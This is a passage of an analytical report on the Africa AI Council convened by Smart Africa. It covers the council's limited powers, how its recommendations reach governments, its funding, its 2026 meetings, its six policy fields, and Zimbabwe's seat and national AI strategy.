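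Smart Africa did not explain what makes a recommendation "actionable". The word would ordinarily mean that an official can tell from the recommendation which ministry should change which rule, and by when. The release also does not specify who should receive the advice, which could be the Board, the member states' ministers, the AU or all of them.

Elsewhere the alliance has described the council's role more broadly. According to the call for nominations in iAfrica, the council would "steer continental AI strategies", influence policy and mobilise investment. Njoya expected it to define common frameworks for African states and speed up the building of digital infrastructure. By December 2026, Africapreneurs was reporting that the council leads and coordinates governments' AI policy work at continental level. None of these descriptions includes any formal powers, so the council can steer a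 government only as far as that government allows.

Smart Africa does not appear to have published a charter or terms of reference for the council. The best guide to the council's limits is therefore the alliance's 2021 founding agreement. That agreement gives the alliance no power to make law for member states or fine them, so the alliance can't pass such a power on to the council. The council has even less authority over a company that ignores its advice.

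The council's power to spend is less clear. The Board could give the council a share of the alliance's yearly budget or let the members choose which projects to fund, but there is no sign that it has done either. "Mobilising" investment probably means persuading banks, donors and companies to put up their own money.

National governments keep the most important powers, such as passing privacy laws, licensing telecoms operators and buying software for public hospitals. The seven ministers on the council hold some of these powers at home, so the council's advice carries more weight than a panel of academics' would. A minister can follow any recommendation that falls within their own authority without waiting for the rest of the alliance.

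### From a working group to a national government

A recommendation meant for all 42 member states would have to go through more stages. Smart Africa has described the bodies involved, but not how a recommendation passes from one to the next, so some of the steps below are inferences.

| Step | How well documented it is |
|---|---|
| A working group prepares a proposal for the council | Inferred. The six groups belong to the council, but Smart Africa has not described how they report to it. |
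| The council adopts a recommendation | Documented in the mandate, but without a voting rule. |
| The Steering Committee considers it | Inferred from the committee's formal leadership of the council. |
| The Board makes a decision | Partly documented. The committee prepares the Board's agenda, but no published rule requires it to include the council's advice. |
| Governments carry out the decision | Documented in the 2021 agreement. Member states promise good faith and keep their sovereignty in how they apply the decision. |

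Some recommendations may not need to go to the Board. At its April 2025 meeting, the Steering Committee endorsed a five-year plan for the alliance's network of cybersecurity authorities and approved the "soft launch" of a digital health network, CIO Africa reported. It left only the health network's official launch to the heads of state. The committee might also settle a recommendation to run a shared training course, while one that asked governments to change their laws would probably go to the heads of state.

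Some people also take part in several steps. The seven ministers who helped to write a recommendation could later vote on it in the Steering Committee. Rwanda is represented at every level above the working groups, since Paula Ingabire belongs to both the council and the committee and Paul Kagame chairs the Board. This overlap should help recommendations win approval, because their supporters can explain them to the other 35 ministers. But it also makes the committee a weaker check on the council than it appears in the table.

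### An example: hospital scans from Kenya and Rwanda

Suppose researchers in Kigali want to build an AI system that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and they need scans from Kenyan hospitals as well as Rwandan ones. Both countries belong to Smart Africa and have ministers on the council. A working group proposes a shared rule with three parts:

- a hospital may send scans across the border once it has removed the patients' names;
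- the researchers must store the scans on servers in one of the two countries;
- nobody may pass the scans to a third party unless both countries' data protection authorities agree.

The first difficulty is deciding which group should write a rule on where medical scans may be stored, because the rule concerns three of them. The call for nominations gives data governance and data ethics to the data group, regulation and standards to the governance group, and data centres to the infrastructure group. If the groups disagree, the council has to settle the matter, but it has no publicly named chair.

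The members may then disagree about the content. Even without a name, a scan's date, the patient's age and the hospital can be enough to identify someone in a small town. The clause on servers would also affect the cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft, which each have an executive on the council. The easiest compromise would be to drop the clause and recommend that states "promote secure data sharing". All the members could agree to that, but it would not clarify what hospitals may send.

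If the rule is kept unchanged, it goes to a committee of ICT ministers, although health ministries usually oversee hospital records. The committee might refer it to the digital health network, which is supposed to help create a single African market for digital health services. That would be sensible, but it would add another round of consultation.

Approval by the Board would be only a political promise. Kenya and Rwanda would each have to compare the rule with their own privacy law, change any conflicting provisions and write instructions for hospitals. If only one of them did so, the scans could not move under the rule. The Board could send the slower government a formal warning, but presidents are unlikely to warn one another over a missed deadline. The rule seems most likely to stall at this last step, because it takes the most work and Smart Africa has the least influence over it.

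Smart Africa's earlier work on digital identity gives a rough idea of how long such projects take. Six African countries signed a declaration on cooperating over personal data and making their digital identity systems compatible. About two years later, at the Conakry summit in November 2025, the alliance unveiled a framework for checking identities across borders in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda, according to Biometric Update. The unveiling does not mean that people are using the framework.

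Kenya and Rwanda could also sign an agreement with each other without the alliance. Ingabire seems to be pursuing a similar agreement with Egypt. In Cairo on 29 June 2026, she and Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, discussed joint AI pilot projects in health care, agriculture, government services and local languages, and agreed to work towards a memorandum of understanding. They also wanted to help shape common African positions on AI governance, which is close to the council's purpose. Yet allAfrica's *Rwanda, Egypt Move to Strengthen Ai, Digital Tech Partnership* (2026) does not mention the council in its account of the talks.

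Two governments can usually agree faster than 42, but bilateral deals become unmanageable as more countries join. A research project with hospitals in ten countries could need 45 agreements, one for each pair, and a project across all 42 member states would need 861. The council therefore has the most to offer on rules that many countries need to share, though these are also the hardest to get through the whole process.

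### Who does the work

All 15 members have other jobs, so staff and the working groups have to do most of the research and drafting. Smart Africa planned a secretariat to run the council, with Rwanda's C4IR and the Kenyan company Qhala helping to set it up.

It is not clear whether this meant a new office or a team inside Smart Africa's existing secretariat in Kigali. A team inside the existing secretariat seems more likely, because Smart Africa has not announced a separate head or address for the council's secretariat, and Didier Nkurikiyimfura, the official who presented the results of the Barcelona meeting, is one of the alliance's directors. The number of people who work on the council is not public.

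Besides planning an office, Qhala was already developing an AI governance toolkit, an index of how ready African workers are for AI, and a framework for a pan-African AI research centre in February 2025, according to Benamara. Smart Africa expected all three to help the council. None seems to have been released under the council's name since.

Qhala, C4IR and Smart Africa also facilitated the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which governments launched at the Kigali summit in April 2025 with support from the Gates Foundation. PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation* describes the declaration as the combined effort of 50 countries. The declaration endorses the council but is not its work, because the council had no members until more than seven months after the launch.

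These three organisations had already shaped much of the agenda when the 15 members first met. Committees usually rely on others to prepare their papers, and busy ministers probably welcome the help, but members who wanted different priorities would have had to push for them.

### Money

Smart Africa does not appear to have published a budget for the council. Qhala raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation for the council's strategic plan, but neither Benamara nor ITWeb reported the amount. The foundation also paid for the consultations that preceded the Steering Committee's April 2025 decision, and this may have been the same money.

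Two later grants, to C4IR and to a body whose name links it to Qhala, were probably not for the council. In November 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $7,374,838 to C4IR over 34 months for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a national programme (Gates Foundation, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2025).

The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records a much smaller, one-month commitment of $50,000 in February 2026. Its stated purpose is to strengthen national coordination and partnerships for responsible AI across African countries, which sounds similar to the council's work. But the entry does not name the council or Smart Africa, and it lists Asia as well as Africa among the regions served. It also cannot be the original start-up funding, because Qhala had raised that a year earlier.

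The alliance's general finances don't settle the question either. Lacina Koné said in an interview at the Conakry summit that Smart Africa's funds had "more than tripled" and that it was coordinating 18 or 19 continental projects. The published interview, Africa News Agency's *African artificial intelligence must be inclusive and rooted in our realities*, does not give the amount or the period over which the funds grew. The World Bank's grant is mainly for training officials and predates the council.

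The council has probably cost little so far. Its two reported meetings took place by video link and at a telecoms congress that ministers and telecoms executives often attend anyway. Six active working groups would need more money, especially if they commission studies, translate drafts into several languages or hire lawyers to compare national laws. Any share of the alliance's budget would need the Board's approval. Without that money, the council will depend on donors, who tend to pay for particular projects, so they would have some say over which questions it takes up first.

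### Meetings in 2026

At the first meeting, on 24 January, members discussed how the council should operate more than what it should recommend. The Algerian ministry's statement, reproduced by Algerian Radio, lists a roadmap for starting the council's work, a schedule of meetings for the year and ways of carrying out "the African strategy on artificial intelligence", presumably the AU's Continental AI Strategy. Planning how to put the AU's strategy into practice would be a useful job for the council, because the strategy leaves most of the work to national governments.

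The roadmap was late. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reported in April that Smart Africa would present it at that year's Transform Africa Summit, but the alliance's announcements there did not mention one. Members were discussing a roadmap by January, but it does not seem to be public.

The working groups were also running late. The Steering Committee endorsed them along with the council in April 2025, and Smart Africa invited experts to apply by that September. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, members were still considering whether to create specialised technical groups, according to the Algerian statement.

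Wolfenden reported on 3 March that the members had met in person for the first time at the mobile industry's congress in Barcelona. Nkurikiyimfura described progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships. Wolfenden names no policy, training course or partner, so it is hard to tell what had progressed in the five weeks since the council's first meeting.

There seem to be no public reports of a third council meeting by early December. That is weak evidence that none took place, because Smart Africa has done little to publicise the meetings. The first became known through a statement from one member's ministry, and the second through a short trade press article. The alliance's ICT ministers met on 24 March, but that was not a council meeting.

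The absence of published advice is more significant, since recommendations to 42 governments are hard to act on if few people have seen them. The council may have sent some privately to ministers or to the Steering Committee. But Smart Africa has had good opportunities to mention them, including a July 2026 statement about Koné's record as director general, which allAfrica carried. The statement listed the council's creation among his achievements and said its purpose was to guide policy and cooperation on AI, but did not credit it with any particular result.

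### The AI Leaders Collective

The working groups were formed sometime between January and December 2026. When Smart Africa launched the AI Leaders Collective in Kigali on 1 December, it presented all six as existing bodies with their own priorities. It does not appear to have published their membership lists.

Smart Africa and its partner, the Digital Impact Alliance, plan to help the working groups through short projects called sprints. Each sprint covers one question from a working group's priorities, and participants from Africa and elsewhere compare what they have tried, what failed and why. For example, the investment group might ask how other countries persuaded banks to lend to data centres. Officials who had offered loan guarantees could explain what the guarantees cost and whether any banks took them up.

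The method suits an advisory body with few staff. A narrow question is easier to answer in a few weeks than a broad one such as how Africa should finance AI, and governments can learn from each other's mistakes without agreeing to a common policy. The partners also have some experience of working this way from six years of cooperation through the Africa Data Leadership Initiative, a peer-learning network for policymakers supported by the UN Economic Commission for Africa.

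The Collective doesn't give the council any new powers. A good answer from a sprint would still have to become a recommendation and go through the steps described above. Koné said the Collective was there to support work already under way through the council. Africapreneurs expects the Collective's results to be easier to track than broad declarations, but this will be true only if Smart Africa publishes both the questions and the answers. The partners did not announce dates for the first sprints.

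## The six fields the council advises on

Smart Africa's six working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, market, investment and governance. When the Steering Committee endorsed the council in early April 2025, it planned for five fields, according to CIO Africa: computing infrastructure, data infrastructure, skills, market uses and governance. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which governments signed in Kigali on 4 April, added investment and grouped its pledges under the same six headings as today's working groups.

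AI Expo Africa's copy of the declaration lists 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa as signatories. That is at least ten more states than belong to Smart Africa. Of the AU's 55 members, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are missing. Ministers and officials signed the text, which has no deadlines or ratification procedure, so it is a statement of intent.

At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Lacina Koné went back to five fields, saying the council would look at computing power, datasets, algorithms, governance and the market, according to the forum's transcript. This list added algorithms and left out talent and investment. The plan probably hadn't changed, because Koné was speaking in a quick opening round and came back to the subject of money later in the session. Koné's organisation had also just signed a declaration that included both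 missing fields.

Koné worried that algorithms could be culturally biased when outsiders train AI systems on African languages. None of the six groups is dedicated to algorithms or safety, but the data and governance groups both cover ethics, so either could take up bias.

Koné also said Africa needed a council because none of its countries could build an AI system alone, so they had to pool their resources. He said they should aim for the most useful AI rather than the most powerful, especially in farming, health care and education. Africa has gained about a billion people since 1980, and Koné argued that schools and hospitals had not grown as fast. The case for pooling is stronger in some of the six fields than in others.

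### Infrastructure

The infrastructure group covers data centres, cloud services, high-performance computing and internet connections. Connections have improved a good deal. Okonji (2026) reported in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity* that Africa has about 60 undersea cables and 1.4 million kilometres of fibre on land, and that roughly 700 million people use 4G, 5G or fibre broadband. But the continent accounts for only about 0.2% of the world's AI compute and 0.3% of its public cloud use.

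Estimates of Africa's data centre capacity vary. The Africa Data Centres Association counted 360 megawatts in operation, or 0.6% of the world total (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*). The association also gives a world figure of 5.5 gigawatts, but 360 megawatts is 6.5% of that, so the figure must measure something narrower than the total behind the 0.6%. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics, whom Okonji quotes, put African capacity at 500 to 600 megawatts.

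The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, estimated Africa's capacity at about 500 megawatts, or 1% of the world's. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (2026) also reported a world total of 122 gigawatts, which would make Africa's share 0.4%. The estimates probably differ in which facilities they include, but all of them put Africa's share at 1% or less.

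Developers are building another 238 megawatts and have 656 more in the pipeline. If they finished everything, Africa would have about 1.25 gigawatts, close to the forecast for 2030 that TechAfrica News (2026) reported. Africa's capacity would then have tripled, but its share of the world's capacity would fall slightly, because global capacity would quadruple under the same forecast.

Electricity limits how fast this can go. In *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, Tredger (2026) reported an estimate by Boyd Chislett of Cassava Technologies, the company behind the AI factory in Cape Town. Chislett estimated that 40,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, would need over 100 megawatts. That is more than a quarter of the capacity the association counted on the continent. Chislett called 40,000 GPUs a very small number by American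 standards, though Cassava's own facility has 2,000.

Some 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). A government that gives a data centre priority on a weak grid will have to justify that decision to those without it. A data centre can also make a new power station easier to finance by buying a steady amount of power for many years. bne IntelliNews' *Africa's data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* describes data centres in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt as such anchor customers.

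The economic case for sharing a facility is that idle chips still cost money. Suppose a centre with 2,000 GPUs costs $20 million a year, and researchers in one country keep a fifth of the chips busy. They use about 3.5 million GPU-hours a year, at roughly $5.70 each. If three more countries with the same needs join, use rises to 14 million hours and the cost per hour falls to about $1.40, leaving aside the extra electricity.

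Many data centre operators report under-used racks and slow returns, and the World Economic Forum sees uncertain demand and the high cost of GPU access as the new constraints. A single GPU costs 75% of yearly output per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*. Kenya's output per person is only a little over $2,000, so those figures must refer to a fairly modest card, and the chips in large AI clusters cost many times more.

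The hardest decision about a shared centre is its location. The host country gets the construction jobs, the tax revenue and legal control over the machines, while its partners help pay for the centre and use it remotely. Many governments are also introducing rules that require companies to store data locally, which increases interest in domestic facilities, according to Clyde & Co's *Legal aspects of data centres in Africa*. If Togo required its health records to stay in the country, it could not use a shared centre in Nigeria for them.

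These storage rules can help attract investment. Zibi argued that infrastructure follows when governments move their own systems onto local servers, because investors then have a reliable first customer. But 42 separate rules would create 42 guaranteed markets, most of them too small for a large AI cluster. The declaration proposes a compromise of regional data centres in all parts of the continent, connected by a fast network, but it doesn't name any sites.

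Some analysts think governments should build less. ISS African Futures' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* cites Lawrence Zhang, a Canadian policy expert, who prefers strict contracts, encryption and purchasing rules to costly new facilities. That approach is probably right for ordinary storage, but it helps less if a foreign government orders a cloud provider to cut off a customer, because the customer's contract doesn't bind that government.

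### Data

Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, and digital systems support only a fraction of them, according to GSMA. A model with little Hausa or Wolof in its training data will handle those languages badly, even if it handles English well. The data group's remit covers the creation, quality, governance and ethics of datasets.

Pooling helps here because languages cross borders. Hausa speakers live in Nigeria and Niger, and Swahili is common across East Africa. If each government paid separately for recordings, they would pay twice for much of the same material and might store it in incompatible formats. Governments could agree on a common format with little effort and without giving up control of their data.

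Ownership is more difficult. In the declaration, governments promised a framework for open datasets and open models, and protection of intellectual property in ways that lead to "equitable benefits". These promises can conflict. Suppose Nigeria and Niger pay people to record a thousand hours of Hausa and publish the recordings for anyone to use. A start-up in Kano can train a speech system on them, but so can Google, which has far more compute and could sell both governments a better product.

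A stricter licence could keep the recordings free for researchers and small African companies and charge large firms, with part of the fee going to the speakers. Someone would then have to check who was using the data, and small companies might stay away if they couldn't afford a lawyer to read the terms. The licence would also be hard to enforce after training. Koné told the forum that nobody can get information back out of a system once it has been used in training, which makes the terms of first access especially important.

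Some researchers think the focus on data is too modest. Yves Kokou argued in October 2026 that African countries should not settle for using AI or even producing data (Whitehead, 2026, *'Not Even a Producer of Data'*). A country that sells recordings and then buys the product made from them keeps only a small part of the profit.

Datasets also need maintenance. FAIR Forward (2026), a German aid programme that supports open training data, found that one-off hackathons were good for testing ideas but rarely led to lasting AI products. Lasting products depended on follow-up, including local infrastructure and rules for the data. This is a reason for governments to share the upkeep of a few good datasets before they announce new ones.

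### Talent

More than 300 million young Africans will reach working age within ten years, according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026). Only a small minority will become AI researchers, so the talent group's field includes schooling, job training and skills for officials as well as university research.

Researchers who do train in Africa often lack the equipment to use what they have learned. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (2024) reported that a developer in a G7 country could try a new version of a model every 30 minutes, while one in Africa might wait up to six days. Access has probably improved a little since.

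A Mail & Guardian article argued that researchers and engineers emigrate because of the shortage of computing equipment. This is plausible, though higher pay abroad must be another reason. The difference matters for the council because a shared computing centre would help to keep people who leave for lack of equipment but do little to keep those who leave for a better salary.

There does not seem to be a reliable count of how many AI specialists leave Africa. Even a good count would miss those who stay in Lagos or Nairobi and work remotely for foreign companies.

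The shortages extend beyond researchers. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* notes that data centre developers import most of the labour they need for installation, and recommends training electricians and other technicians. This training takes less time than a doctorate, and the jobs can't move abroad because they are tied to the data centre.

Sharing makes most sense for advanced training. A small country might have three good doctoral candidates in machine learning and one person able to supervise them, while ten countries together could fill a programme. The declaration's signatories promised stronger doctoral programmes and backed an African AI Scientific Panel to study the technology's risks and opportunities. For shared programmes to work, universities would have to recognise each other's degrees and governments would have to issue student visas without long delays.

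The main obstacle is that one country may pay while another benefits. If Chad funds a doctorate in Kigali and the graduate stays there, Chad loses a researcher even though Africa keeps one. Chad's finance minister may reasonably ask why Chadian taxpayers should pay for Rwanda's workforce. Requiring host countries to share the cost of training graduates who stay could help, but governments would have to negotiate the rule.

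Courses for officials should be easier to coordinate. In September 2026, the African Development Bank (AfDB) and UNDP's AI Hub launched a free AI course for public officials with Google and the training company Apolitical, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). Smart Africa already has World Bank money to train policymakers and officials. The council could recommend a shared curriculum and check what the courses teach about buying AI, since Google sells AI and helps run one of the courses.

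### Market

The market group covers start-ups, business models and sales of AI products. Four large economies (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt) received more than 83% of the funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to AU commissioner Lerato Mataboge, quoted by News Ghana.

A start-up with few customers at home soon needs to expand abroad. To sell in Ghana and Benin, for example, a Togolese company that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs may have to register two more companies, follow two more privacy laws and accept payment in another currency. Its software hardly changes, but its legal costs rise with each country it enters. A Nigerian competitor can put off these costs for years because its home market is so large.

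This matters more for AI aimed at ordinary Africans than for software that banks buy. According to UNDP, the AfDB projects that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035 if the benefits are widely spread, with 58% of the gain in agriculture, wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, finance and health. The total is optimistic, but the list of sectors is useful. Small farmers and market traders can each pay very little, so a company that serves them needs many customers.

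The signatories of the declaration want to use the African Continental Free Trade Area to help companies expand. They also promised a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. A shared sandbox would save the Togolese company little time unless other regulators, such as Ghana's, accepted the results of a test in Togo.

The trade area already has a Digital Trade Protocol, and ISS African Futures recommends that governments adopt and enforce it. Enforcement is the difficult part. A protocol can require a country to treat a neighbour's software company fairly, but if an official doesn't, the company needs a working regulator or court to handle its complaint.

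The declaration takes an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI but doesn't define an African company. InstaDeep began in Tunisia but has a German owner, and Orange has millions of African customers but a French parent. A rule based on ownership would exclude both, while a rule based on where staff work might admit Google. Governments may also prefer suppliers from their own country to those from elsewhere in Africa, which would defeat the purpose of a common market.

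### Investment

In the declaration, governments promised to set up a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with public, private and philanthropic money. It would invest in infrastructure, companies, training and research. The declaration does not schedule contributions or name a manager. News Ghana reported in January 2026 that the fund was still largely on paper, and there is no sign that any government, bank or company has publicly committed money to it since.

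News Ghana also wrote that the council was meant to oversee the fund. The declaration gives the council no such role and covers the two in separate sections. The article is a weak source on this point because it still described the council's structure as unclear two months after Smart Africa had named the members.

In June 2025, Koné mentioned American plans worth $500 billion and French ones worth $200 billion, and asked what Africa would declare. The question is a little odd, because Smart Africa had signed the declaration with its $60 billion figure two months earlier. Koné expected African money to be "blended", coming from both governments and companies, and thought mobile operators had good reason to invest because they already own data centres.

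It would be a very large fund by African standards. African start-ups raised a little over $200 million for AI in two years, according to News Ghana, so $60 billion is about 300 times as much. Other announcements are smaller, and only some of them involve firm commitments:

- The AfDB and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, with the aim of raising up to $10 billion and creating 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026).
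- Akinwumi Adesina, a former AfDB president, proposed a separate $10 billion fund in November 2026 as part of a wider $50 billion plan, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*.
- The United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, Amazon committed $1.7 billion up to 2029 and Microsoft pledged $296 million, according to Techsoma.
- The board of the Africa Finance Corporation, a development lender, approved up to $100 million for technology fund managers in May 2026, according to Africa Tech Summit's *Africa Finance Corporation Approves US$100 Million Commitment to Africa-Focused Technology Fund Managers* (2026). That money is for technology in general.

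By October 2026, UNDP was describing the AI 10 Billion Initiative as a plan to "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for ten years from money that governments, development banks and investors already have, which makes it closer to a coordinator than a fund. The partners planned to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. They expected the same $10 billion to create 25 million jobs, down from 40 million in February, and did not explain the change.

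Adesina's proposal suggests that the Africa AI Fund has not become the obvious place to invest. In November 2026, the AfDB warned that Africa was benefiting only to a limited extent from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

A shared fund could still be useful, because a small state that cannot risk several hundred million dollars on one data centre could own a small part of ten. African governments already pay into common funds. In the latest round for the African Development Fund, which the AfDB runs for low-income countries, 23 African states contributed, 19 of them for the first time, according to *Statement From William Asiko*. The round raised $11 billion, the most in the fund's history. The Africa AI Fund would need to raise more than five times that, without an institution that donors already know.

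Many governments have little to contribute. African public debt averaged 66% of output in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to AfDB figures reported by News Ghana. Governments that do contribute will want projects in their own countries. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared nine global funds and found that the more effective ones tended to have independent review bodies protected from politics. Ministers may object to this model, because it would keep them from choosing the Africa AI Fund's individual projects.

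### Governance

Counts of African countries with an AI strategy differ. The AU found six with stand-alone strategies in 2024, and Koné put the number at 19 in June 2025. News Ghana wrote that fewer than a dozen had comprehensive strategies that year, while the Africa Data Centres Association counted 15 formal ones in early 2026, according to Mzekandaba. Some of these counts probably include drafts or general digital strategies. The number has clearly risen since 2024, but most African states still don't have an AI strategy.

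A strategy is a plan that doesn't legally bind companies. Nobody seems to have published a count of African states with binding laws specifically on AI, and the number is probably very small. Data protection laws are much more common. Mzekandaba reported that more than 40 states have such a law or an authority to enforce one, and that five more are drafting laws. These laws apply to AI when it uses personal data, for example to decide who gets a loan. They mostly wouldn't apply to a system that predicts harvests from satellite images, even if a bad forecast led a government to import too little food.

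Enforcement is also weak, because regulators lack staff, money and technical knowledge. South Africa's score of 27.61 out of 100 on the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI was the highest in Africa, according to News Ghana. National strategies face similar problems. Mauritania was one of the first African countries to write one, but its representative at the June 2025 forum, Matchiane Soueid Ahmed, said a shortage of experts and poor coordination between parts of government had slowed progress.

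The governance group deals with regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics. Koné thought national policies could differ as long as they were compatible and shared minimum standards on ethics, inclusion and sustainability, and he did not want the group to produce one policy for every country. This is sensible, since countries as different as Nigeria and the Seychelles are unlikely to need the same regulator. Regional blocs are also writing AI policy, so a country may have to make its rules compatible with theirs too.

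States could gain a lot by sharing technical work. Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan organisation Pollicy, told the forum that governments should have to assess an AI system's effects on the public before they use it. A good assessment needs engineers, lawyers and people who know the communities concerned. If Kenya had already assessed a system for paying welfare benefits, Malawi could start from that report and check only what differed in Malawi. A large supplier would also take a common rule for 42 countries more seriously than a rule from one small market.

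Governments could share assessments without a new treaty. The declaration's signatories already support a platform where governments can exchange policy guides and experience. But many governments may not want to publish their assessments, particularly those of police or surveillance systems. The country that does the first assessment would also pay for work that others use for free.

### A shared project in practice

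The African language models project that GSMA announced in October 2025 is a test of Koné's claim about pooling. Six of its 14 named partners were mobile operators (Airtel, Axian, Ethio Telecom, MTN, Orange and Vodacom), and the others included research groups, start-ups and Cassava. An earlier feasibility study by GSMA and its members concluded that African language models were technically possible and could pay for themselves if the partners worked together.

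The partners planned working groups on data, compute, talent and policy, which are similar to the council's fields. Five months later, the talent group had produced GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways* (2026), a study that used a survey of experts, interviews and labour market data to help plan a pilot programme across Africa. The council moved more slowly, and its members were still discussing whether to create technical groups two months after their appointment.

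Progress on the models themselves is harder to see. GSMA did not announce a budget, a release date or a target number of languages when it launched the project. According to *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026), GSMA signed a partnership with UNDP in October 2026 that made access to compute the priority. So a year after the launch, GSMA was still looking for ways to get developers the computing power that models require.

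So far the project is good evidence that pooling can bring competitors together, since several of these operators compete for the same subscribers. It has not yet shown that pooling produces better or cheaper models, and the study that predicted these gains came from organisations with an interest in the project.

The partners also had an easier task than governments would. A mobile operator can join a project when its management agrees, but a government that wants to contribute hospital records or tax revenue may need a new law, a budget vote and the consent of several ministries. An election can also lead to a reversal of that decision partway through the project.

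## Zimbabwe's seat and Tatenda Mavetera's appointment

Zimbabwe's ICT ministry announced Mavetera's appointment on its X account in January 2026. The earliest firmly dated report, from Skyz Metro Radio, appeared on 8 January. Smart Africa had published Mavetera's name with those of the other 14 members about seven weeks earlier, on 18 November.

Bhebhe reported that the ministry called the seat a recognition of Zimbabwe's policy readiness and commitment to innovation. Its main reasons were a Cabinet-approved national AI strategy and Zimbabwe's leading role in Smart Africa's Agritech Blueprint, a plan for digital technology in farming. Zhakata, in the state-owned Herald, and the private outlet 263Chat repeated both reasons. 263Chat added that the appointment was "widely viewed" as recognition of the country's digital vision, but named nobody who held that view.

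Smart Africa itself did not say why it chose Mavetera. Zimbabwe's strategy may have helped, but it can't have been enough alone to win a seat, since several countries with older strategies have no minister on the council.

The ministry also gave the wrong date for Cabinet's approval of its AI strategy. It said November 2025, and most of the press repeated this. The official briefing, available as Veritas' *Post-Cabinet Press Briefing* (2025), dates the approval to 14 October. Mavetera welcomed the decision that week, as Mushonga reported in *Zimbabwe cabinet greenlights AI strategy* (2025). Cabinet acted a month after Smart Africa's call for nominations closed and five weeks before the alliance published its list, so the selectors could have known about the approval.

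### The national AI strategy

In June 2025, Cabinet approved an assessment of Zimbabwe's readiness for AI, according to Made in *Govt unveils national AI strategy*. The ministry then held consultations in Harare, Bulawayo and Masvingo. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the finished strategy on 13 March 2026, two months after the ministry used it to explain Mavetera's appointment.

The strategy runs to 2030. Its main aim is to turn an economy that depends on natural resources into one based on knowledge, and to make Zimbabwe a regional centre for AI, iAfrica reported. It has six pillars: talent, infrastructure, adoption, governance, research and international cooperation. Mavetera announced five projects at the launch and promised to start them within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, according to Zimbabwe Now's *Zimbabwe Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*:

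- the AI Grand Challenge, a competition for innovators, with a first round on food security;
- Project Pangolin, a national platform for datasets and computing power;
- Nzwisiso.ai, a public campaign to teach people about AI;
- the Innovation Crucible, a regulatory sandbox;
- the Mugove Innovation Fund for start-ups.

The government also plans a National AI Council, a domestic body separate from the Africa AI Council, to set the direction, and an implementation office to coordinate the work, according to OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026). The office would be part of Mavetera's ministry. A planned National Digital Regulatory Committee would regulate AI and report to POTRAZ, the telecoms regulator, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation*.

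No Act of Parliament backs any of these bodies. Magaya writes in *Strategy without statute* that the strategy has no Act behind it either, so citizens can't sue under it and regulators can't fine a company for ignoring it. Magaya, a law graduate who runs an AI compliance firm in Harare, wants Parliament to receive a draft AI Act within 12 to 18 months. Such a law would bring the firm business, but that doesn't affect the legal argument.

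Magaya's other main criticism is that the strategy has no implementation budget. The plans include a high-performance computing centre and data centres built to Tier IV, the industry's highest reliability standard. One Tier IV centre typically costs tens of millions of US dollars, excluding staff and electricity, and the government has not published a cost for any of the facilities. The first phase also includes AI literacy in primary schools by the end of 2026, although Zimbabwe has been short of teachers for more than a decade.

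The strategy's progress is hard to track. The government's entry in the OECD database lists public dashboards as one way it will monitor the strategy, but Magaya found none in mid-2026, more than halfway through the first phase. Magaya repeated the complaint in *Strategy Without Statute*, a shorter version of the essay published by African Law Matters.

The clearest step came late in the year, when Cabinet approved a National AI Charter with rules on ethics, oversight and accountability, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (17 November 2026). Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI* reports that the charter includes a complaints process and that the information minister, Zhemu Soda, said it introduced binding commitments. Cabinet can bind ministries this way. But Magaya's objection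 to the strategy also applies to the charter, and a private bank or employer would probably have to obey it only if Parliament or a regulator gave it legal force.

By 4 December the government had told every ministry and agency to appoint an AI liaison officer and write an implementation plan (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer*, 2026). The order is useful because it makes someone in each ministry responsible for the work. The five projects are less advanced. On 30 November Mavetera was still describing plans for an "AI for Impact Challenge" with universities (Nyandoro, *From idea to impact*, 2026). This may be the Grand Challenge renamed.

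### The ministry's money

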